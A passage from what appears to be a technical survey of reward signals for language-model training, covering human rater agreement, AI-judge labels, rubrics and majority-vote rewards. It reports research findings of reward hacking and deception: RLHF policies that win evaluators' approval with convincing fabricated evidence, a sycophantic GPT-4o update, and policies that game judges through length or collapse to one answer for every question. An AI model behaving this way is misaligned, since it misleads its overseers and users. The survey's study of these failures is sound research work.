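| *PADMÉ* | Three annotators, average over pairs of people | 68% |

The last figure follows from the vote counts. The three annotators were unanimous on 77 of 150 items and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. Many papers instead report a score that corrects for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators in *PADMÉ* scored 0.35.

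The tasks differ too much for the table to show whether rating has improved since 2020. It does suggest that part of the disagreement comes from the question raters are asked, since crowdworkers agreed more often when they could judge helpfulness and safety separately. Discussing comparisons also raises agreement, to about 95% among researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project, though their judgements were then no longer independent.

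### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to win approval also made it more accurate. Their models answered questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After training, evaluators approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. They also accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

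| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of correctness | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on those of the original models. On the question task, the trained models' answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer internal contradictions. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote themselves.

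*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the common reading of the original paper as a result about ordinary training. They checked the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The policy received a shortened passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the other changes mattered too.

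They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and his co-authors replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters often lack the time to check a long source. The results are compatible, because a policy mainly learns to persuade when neither it nor the source of its reward has access to the evidence, whereas giving the right answer may be the easiest way to win approval when both have access.

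OpenAI ran into a related problem with ratings from its users in 2025. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

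These users rated the answers themselves, so no contractor had to guess what they wanted. But a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, and a person who enjoys being told to quit their job may feel differently a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation is an early assessment by an interested party and includes no figures. The company released several changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the sycophancy.

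### When many raters help

Some of the errors individual raters make average out when their judgements are combined. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single contractor. Independent errors would produce about that gain. If two people are each right with probability $q$ and err independently, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 72% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such contractors would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher who is right 83% of the time in 78% of cases.

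This calculation cannot detect a mistake that contractors and researchers share, because it counts a shared mistake as agreement. Suppose 101 raters independently judge a misleading argument. If each has a 60% chance of recognizing that it is misleading, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each instead has a 60% chance of being fooled, the majority will be wrong just as often, and adding raters will increase its error rate.

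Raters seem to share some leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges favoured structured answers in 89.5% of comparisons and wordier ones in 60.1%. The human choices used to train popular reward models already leaned towards such features, and training appeared to magnify the imbalance. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, most evaluators became less accurate. Their errors had a common cause in the outputs, so hiring more evaluators under the same time limit would not have removed them.

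Labelling errors can be especially harmful when the two responses are close in quality. Wu trained reward models on preference data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. Wu also used a reward model trained on clean labels to estimate the difference in quality within each pair. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. In ordinary labelling, a shared preference for long or confident responses is also most likely to determine the label when the pair is close.

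Developers rarely collect enough labels per item to average. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives three per item as typical of existing preference datasets. On some tasks, models trained on labels chosen for their coherence have performed better than models trained on crowd labels.

### Human labels that a model produced

Averaging also assumes that the labels come from people. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Their tasks included rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors interviewed, told Cox that it prohibits language models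 on its projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

If a contractor pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the dataset still lists the label as human. The label now records a model's judgement, perhaps that of a model closely related to the policy, so it is less grounded than its description suggests. A reward model trained on the dataset learns the chatbot's preferences along with the contractors'.

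The usual quality checks may miss raters who rely on a chatbot, and a company that keeps the raters who agree most with their colleagues could even end up favouring them. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot responses. On a chance-corrected scale, the agreement between OpenAI's o3 and their average score was 0.58, while the agreement between individual crowdworkers and the average of the others was only 0.32.

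Reviewers have few other ways to tell. The internal instructions that Cox obtained describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers to use them. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs may reveal that a chatbot wrote a critique, but a choice between two answers contains no wording to inspect.

The evidence consists of internal documents and interviews with a few anonymous contractors. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another, who had worked for several AI companies, described the different problem of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The documents and interviews don't show what share of labels came from a model, or whether any of those labels were used in training.

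## Labels and grades produced by another model

To collect labels from a model, many developers now write down what makes an output good, sample candidate outputs from the policy, and ask another language model, the judge, to compare or score them. These labels are known as AI feedback. Developers either train a reward model on them or use the judge's scores directly as the reward.

A judge model can read the whole contract for every summary it grades, so it may catch a wrong notice period that a hurried human grader would miss. It may also misread the clause in the same way as the model being trained. Its accuracy depends largely on what it is given besides the summary, which may be only a general principle or may include the contract and the correct figure.

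### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people which outputs were harmful, so they replaced those labels with 16 principles written in plain English. They acknowledge that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way.

In the first of two training stages, a model already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, doing this four times per prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

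In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate judge, usually a model with no training beyond pretraining, received the conversation, one principle and the two responses marked A and B. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to the two letters as the label. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model's loss on that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.7 \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.3 \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

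If the judge gives a 70% probability that response A is better than B, the loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by about 0.85. With an all-or-nothing label, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. This meant that the loss was smallest at a gap of no more than 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

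The final reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers talked to a policy trained with this reward model and to one trained on human labels for both qualities. They rated the first as more harmless at a given level of helpfulness.

That test somewhat favoured the AI labels. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, whereas crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection. Still, written principles are easier to revise than human labels. When the policy became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles and had the judge label the pairs again. With human labels, they would have needed to hire people for another round.

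### The same pairs with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels for the same response pairs. The pairs and human labels came from existing datasets. PaLM 2 Large produced the AI labels by writing out its reasoning, then giving a probability for each response. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

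Human raters then preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model for 71% of summaries and 63% of helpful dialogues, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and a statistical correction for length lowered the summary figures to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. Raters judged 88% of responses harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

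The reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices for 74.2% of summary pairs, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Yet raters liked the two summary policies equally. A reward model trained on human labels may partly learn the labelers' habits, which would help it predict their other choices without improving the policy.

Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model. The judge rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Raters preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version trained with a reward model, or 56% after the length correction. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of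 the time.

### Rubrics

A judge that has to say which summary is better must decide for itself what matters. A rubric makes some of that decision in advance by listing separate criteria. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the judge's verdicts into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise:

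$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the rubric for the contract summary has a weight of 5 for stating the 60-day notice period, 3 for mentioning automatic renewal and −2 for using legal jargon. A summary that gives the right period, omits renewal and avoids jargon earns $(5+0+2)/10 = 0.7$. One that gives 30 days but mentions renewal, also without jargon, earns 0.5, and a blank page earns 0.2 because it contains no jargon. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a simpler version with only positive weights, where the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

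The first criterion in this example contains the correct figure, so the judge only has to look for it in the summary. The label is well grounded if a person who read the contract wrote the criterion, but a criterion written by a model is only as accurate as that model's reading of the contract.

Developers use criteria written by experts and criteria written by models. For a training run in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had prepared an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, and a Gemini model graded the outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models propose criteria, which are then merged into one list. A program checks the criteria it can match against a known target, such as "60 days", and a judge model grades the rest using a reference text.

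*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, describes a similar division of labour. The model predicts what a computer environment will return after an AI agent acts. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and for some examples a program also marks the prediction right or wrong. The recipe combines the judge's scores and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1, with the program as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. Software removes the model's reasoning before the judge sees the prediction, so that the model cannot raise its score by praising its own work.

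### Judges that reason before grading

The reward model in the first section returns only a number. A generative reward model writes an assessment of two answers and then names the better one. Such models need training examples that include reasons, but most preference datasets contain only choices.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a second model on about 40,500 examples to write a justification for whichever label it received. This model then justified the labels on a million existing comparisons, and the judge trained on the result. In each of three further rounds, the judge labelled 500,000 new pairs, the second model justified those labels, and the judge trained on them too. Majority votes and a confidence threshold removed the least reliable labels.

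The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the better answer on two standard tests. The first three judges have 8 billion parameters and learned from the same labelled data.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that returns a number | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Plain generative reward model | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 72.5% | 59.8% |

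GRAM-R² also had the 1.5 million extra pairs, so the reasons may not account for the whole gain. The second model will produce reasons for a wrong label as readily as for a right one, much like the participants in Wu's experiment who defended choices they had not made. A judge trained on its output could learn to write convincing reasons for wrong verdicts.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric, and a judge uses it to reason about two answers and choose between them. Training rewards a choice that matches the preference recorded in the dataset, so a rubric that leads the judge to repeat a labeller's mistake counts as a success.

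### A reference answer from the policy's own attempts

Gunjal and colleagues' Rubrics as Rewards method derived its criteria from reference answers. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a reference. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting policy merges them into a single answer, then turns that answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o checks each of the original eight answers against the criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets. For a question about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might include suggesting changes in diet and recommending a visit to a doctor.

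Merging can help because different attempts make mistakes in different places. On MATH500, Qwen 3 4B's merged answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86.3% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong, which no method of choosing among the attempts could achieve.

Jayalath and colleagues trained three small policies on health questions and tested them on 500 held-out conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had written the criteria. They compared the policy's own criteria with the physicians' and with a direct verdict on whether an answer matched the merged one:

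| Policy | Before training | Trained on its own criteria | Trained on physicians' criteria | Trained on a direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.01. GPT-4o was the judge in training and also applied the physicians' criteria in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o accepts. Training on the physicians' criteria had the same advantage, so comparing those two columns is fairer than comparing with the untrained policy. On MATH500, which was scored against an answer key, accuracy rose by 5 to 14 percentage points. The policies had trained on the test problems, but without the answers.

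The merging step and the prompts for writing and checking the criteria all omit the original question. If five of eight contract summaries wrongly gave the notice period as 30 days, the merged summary might do so too, and a criterion might then require it. GPT-4o would mark down the correct summaries, and it could not detect the error because its prompt does not include the contract. The contract can influence the reward only through the policy's own attempts, so these labels do not meet the second part of the definition of grounding. They can still improve the policy while its attempts together contain more correct information than any single attempt. Once the attempts become alike, the merged answer adds little and the policy stops improving.

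### What still connects the labels to the facts

Jayalath and colleagues write that their pipeline uses no human annotation. That is true of the new prompts, but the policies had already been instruction-trained, and GPT-4o's developers had trained it partly on human feedback. In Constitutional AI, the model that criticised and rewrote the answers had learned to be helpful from human preferences. Human judgement therefore still influences the new labels indirectly, through the earlier training of these models.

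A judge model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. A principle that favors the less harmful response gives the judge a criterion, but no information about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The judge learned that from text people wrote. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2 Large matched human choices between summaries 78.0% of the time and the Extra-Small version 62.7%, so the judge's size matters as well as its instructions.

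A judge model cannot learn the facts of a particular private contract from pretraining. To grade answers about the contract, it needs the document, a correct reference answer, or a criterion from someone who has checked the facts. These are also the best protection when the judge and the policy share a misconception, because the judge no longer has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

### Order, length and related models

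Lee and colleagues tested for position bias by showing the judge each pair of summaries twice, once in each order. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The Extra-Small version did so for 56%, nearly always the second.

Averaging the two results removes much of this bias. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so the pair is correctly treated as close to a tie. But this method requires running the judge twice on each pair, and it does not show which summary is better. With the smallest judge, more than half of the pairs would produce weak labels like this one.

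The preference for longer answers has larger effects, because a policy can always write more. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions with the same rubrics and changed only the judge. They then measured the answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with a limit of 1,024 tokens on each answer:

| Judge used in training | Average length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | HealthBench score |
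|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

The penalty brought answers back to nearly their original length, and the score went up slightly. The low score for gpt-oss-120b probably reflects answers that the token limit cut off, since no trained policy scored below 0.296 in the main test, which allowed 8,192 tokens.

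*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds both corrections into the reward. The policy compares its own answers, with half of the comparisons in each order. The method ignores any comparison in which one answer is more than about 20% longer than the other, and gives a larger reward to a shorter winner.

In Liu and colleagues' main test, the policy's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which judge was used in training. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. So the choice of judge affected how many questions the policy got right as well as how its answers read.

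Using two judges helped only when their scores were combined carefully. A policy trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores reached 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 reached by training on each judge alone. When Liu and colleagues ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. Their best version used DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain, and reached 0.364. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench test, which may have raised that score. On GPQA Diamond, the best pair beat the best single judge by only 0.6 points, less than one question on the half of the set used for testing.

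Combining repeated answers from one judge is a weaker remedy. Voting over 16 answers raised GRAM-R²'s accuracy on RM-Bench by 0.4 points. In Lee and colleagues' tests, averaging a judge's verdicts over 16 randomly sampled lines of reasoning lowered its agreement with people by up to 5 points, perhaps because the sampled reasoning was poorer.

A judge may also favour its own text or that of related models. This is harder to measure than position bias because the favoured text may really be better, and there is no equivalent of swapping the order of the answers. Liu and colleagues cite work by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller judges from different families reduced this bias and outperformed one large judge. Using a different judge after training is a partial check. *Autorubric* reports a test in which a GPT model graded a policy trained with a Gemini judge. The result was in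 the same direction as under the original judge, but the test also used newly sampled answers, so it could not isolate the effect of changing the judge.

### Comparing AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06, including judging the pair of responses in both orders, and a human label $0.67. These estimates use 2023 list prices and leave out the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge. In the *Autorubric* run, the judge cost about $12 for 50 updates, or less than a cent each time training used a prompt.

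Models also agree with one another more often than people do, as the *TaP* figures showed. This is useful when they are right, but they can also share a mistake, which makes their agreement harmful.

It is harder to establish which labels are more accurate, because many studies count agreement with people as accuracy. On that measure, a judge is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the labeller. Agreement also depends on which pairs are chosen. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% agreement on summaries with the 73% to 77% that an earlier study reported for people, but they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident, and those were probably easier.

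Tests of the finished policy avoid some of these problems, depending on who or what grades it:

| Study | Source of the training labels | Yardstick for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Crowdworkers' choices |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 or people | Human raters |
| Jayalath and colleagues | GPT-4o with the policy's own criteria | GPT-4o with physicians' criteria; an answer key for mathematics |
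| Liu and colleagues | Five judges with fixed rubrics | GPT-4o mini on HealthBench; an answer key for science |
| Ou and colleagues | The policy's comparisons of its own answers | GPT-4o for summaries and stories |

A model used for evaluation can share the biases of the model that judged outputs during training. Ou and colleagues compared their policy with one rewarded for word overlap with human-written summaries, and GPT-4o rated their policy's summaries better almost every time. Those summaries averaged 1,190 characters, compared with 248 for the other policy's, so the result may reflect length as much as quality.

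In the studies with human raters, AI labels gave better results than human labels for harmlessness, with little difference for summaries and helpful dialogue. AI judges look weaker on hard questions of fact and reasoning. GPT-4o scored 59.8% on JudgeBench, not far above chance, though newer judges that reason before giving a verdict do much better. People also have trouble with such questions, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did.

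Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. The HealthBench results are consistent with this advice. Jayalath and colleagues found that the policies' own criteria worked about as well in training as the physicians' criteria, but they needed the physicians' criteria to make the comparison.

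## Rewards from a model's agreement with itself

A judge is useful only if it is often right about the answers it grades, and there may be no such judge for the strongest models on the hardest questions. Intrinsic rewards need no judge, because the trainer computes them from the policy's own outputs or from the probabilities it gave to its own tokens. Training can therefore use questions whose answers nobody knows. In the jacket problem from the first section, six of the policy's eight samples gave the wrong answer, £84, and a reward for matching the majority reinforced that mistake. The majority is right on many other questions, so whether the reward helps depends on how often that happens and on what else the policy can do to raise its score.

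### Confidence and votes

He and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into two families. One rewards confidence. The policy is confident about its next token if nearly all the probability is on one candidate. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Averaging it over a completion of $|y|$ tokens and reversing the sign gives a reward:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

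Self-certainty, the reward in a method called Intuitor, measures how far the probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With only two possible tokens, a 50:50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0. A 90:10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51, so it earns a higher reward whether the reward is for low entropy or for self-certainty. Other versions use the probability of the whole completion, or the average of its logarithm per token, which researchers call trajectory-level entropy. None of these formulas refers to the final answer.

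The other family rewards agreement across samples. With $N$ samples, the majority vote described in the first section gives each completion

$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\big]$$

which is 1 for a match with the most common answer and 0 otherwise. That answer serves as a pseudo-label in place of an answer key. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses this reward with GRPO on the questions of a benchmark, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on the same questions. Voting requires a program that can extract the final answers and tell when two of them match, so it suits mathematics better than essays. One variant groups answers by meaning and rewards each with its group's share of the samples.

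### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues worked out where the majority vote leads. As with the two contract summaries earlier, the odds change by a factor that depends on the reward gap and $\beta$. Here the gap between the majority answer and any other is always 1. If $p$ is the majority answer's probability before a round of training and $p'$ the best value for that round,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

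With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 45% would rise to 69% after one full round, 86% after two and 94% after three. A real update produces only part of a full round's increase.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same throughout training and that each update raises its probability. He and colleagues checked both assumptions in training runs. They conclude that, under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, and the final policy is the original one restricted to completions that end in that answer. They call this sharpening and argue that other intrinsic rewards have a similar effect.

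The result holds only if the updates don't shrink too quickly, because a probability that rises with every update could still level off below 1. The derivation also measures the penalty from the current policy in each round. Most recipes measure it from a frozen copy instead, and the probability would then stop at a ceiling, although that ceiling is very close to 1 when $\beta$ is small.

Suppose a policy faces 100 questions, 70 familiar and 30 misleading. It answers the familiar questions correctly 60% of the time. On the misleading ones, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 51%. Full sharpening raises accuracy to 100% on the familiar questions and lowers it to 0% on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy rises to 70%.

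A majority vote over many samples from the original policy would already have scored 70%. Training makes a single sample as good as that vote, which saves computation, but it also removes right answers that the policy used to produce. Eight samples on a misleading question would include at least one right answer 94% of the time before training, but never after full sharpening. A later run with an answer key could not restore the right answers, because eight wrong answers earn the same reward and produce no update.

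The index $1-a-b$ from the section on checkers shows the same problem, which an average over a dataset can hide. Over all 100 questions, the vote accepts 82% of correct completions and 28% of wrong ones, so the index is a respectable 0.55. On the familiar questions, the index is 1. On the misleading questions, the vote rejects every correct completion and accepts 64% of the wrong ones, so the index is −0.64 and training makes wrong answers more common.

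With few samples, luck also affects the vote. If the other wrong answers to a misleading question are all different, the right answer beats the popular wrong one in about 24% of votes with eight samples and about 7% with 64. A larger vote therefore makes the popular wrong answer more likely to win, as adding human raters does when they share a mistake. A few lucky votes early in training could change which answer eventually wins. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that some errors in these labels cannot generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision.

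### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the majority vote for rewards, and compared it with a run that used the answer key. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. At first the majority-vote run did as well as the answer-key run or better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and a shrinking share of its rewards matched those the answer key would have given.

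They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, divergence penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the policy worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The way training failed depended on the reward:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
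| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole completion | Answers became too short |
| Token-level or trajectory-level entropy | Answers filled up with repetition |

The formulas account for the last two rows. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer has a probability of about 0.005 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so the policy can raise its reward by writing less. The entropy rewards are averages over tokens. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so each repetition improves the average.

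Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, saw similar failures when they trained Qwen2.5-3B for about six passes through a set of 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose sharply in the first pass with all three confidence rewards they tried. Token-level entropy then failed first, followed by trajectory-level entropy and self-certainty. The policy trained on self-certainty had learned to follow its answer with new, unrelated questions that it could write with confidence. Over the course of training, the rewards had almost no correlation with true accuracy. Someone without an answer key would have seen no sign of trouble in the average self-certainty.

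To study sharpening, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. In two cases it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in one it did the reverse. These results match the theorem well, but the collapse on the full dataset does not, because accuracy in the worked example rises to 70% and stays there.

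### One answer for every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found out what the policy was doing after such a collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority vote of 32 samples per question. They ran the experiment on three datasets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME competition problems, and DAPO. For comparison, they trained the same model with the correct answers.

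On the MATH and AIME problems, training on majority-vote answers matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers, within statistical error. Peak accuracy on held-out tests was about double that of the untrained model for MATH, AIME and DAPO. On DAPO, which is harder, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first, but the majority-vote run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance with correct answers, and then deteriorated. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to the same decline.

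At the moment of collapse, the majority-vote reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. Its outputs had become essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. If all 32 samples end in the same number, they all match the majority and earn the maximum reward, even if that number has nothing to do with the question.

The worked example treats each question separately, so the policy settles on the answer it originally gave most often to each one. The reward would be just as high if it gave the same answer to every question. Only the divergence penalty distinguishes these outcomes. Making a policy always give an answer that it originally gave with probability $p$ adds at least $-\ln p$ to the divergence. This is 0.80 for the popular wrong answer, at 45%, and 13.8 for an irrelevant number with a probability of one in a million.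 Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. If it applies to the whole completion, the penalties are 0.0008 and 0.0138, which are too small compared with a reward of 1 to stop the policy from choosing the irrelevant number.

A policy can reach this state because it uses the same weights to answer every question. An update that makes an answer more likely on one question can make it slightly more likely on others. If it becomes the most common answer to a second question, the vote rewards it there too, and the theorem's assumption of a stable majority no longer holds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback on a single question, where a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round. Shafayat and colleagues think a policy collapses sooner on difficult problems because repeating one answer is easier to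 learn than solving them.

Their remedies fit this explanation. In one experiment, they collected the original model's majority-vote answers once and used them as a fixed answer key. A template answer then earned a reward only when it matched the stored answer. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes. Fixed labels do not correct the misleading questions, but they keep the damage close to the level in the worked example.

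Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Shafayat and colleagues chose these either by how often the original model was right or by how large a share of its answers agreed. The second method needs no answer key. Both methods delayed the collapse, and over three passes, accuracy became comparable to that from training on the full dataset with correct answers.

### Small datasets and test-time training

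Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, so problems in the smaller subsets were repeated many more times. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the three smallest sizes with different random seeds gave the same result. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

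He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset changes the policy's answers to particular questions without changing its general behaviour. A related reason is that, under the update rule, a question stops contributing once all its samples agree. With 32 questions, this soon happens to all of them, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree.

This makes intrinsic rewards safer for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it is about to answer. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then levelled off without collapsing. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on 30 competition problems, but the trained model improved only slightly on a majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained model. We would expect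 this from the worked example, because voting already provides much of what sharpening achieves.

In one experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and received more than 40% of the vote. None of the pseudo-labels was correct after 100 training steps, yet the policy improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which the correctness of the labels can't explain. In a smaller experiment, they trained on six problems, one at a time, where the completion with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Two other problems changed from wrong to right, but training had also corrected those two in the single-problem runs, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

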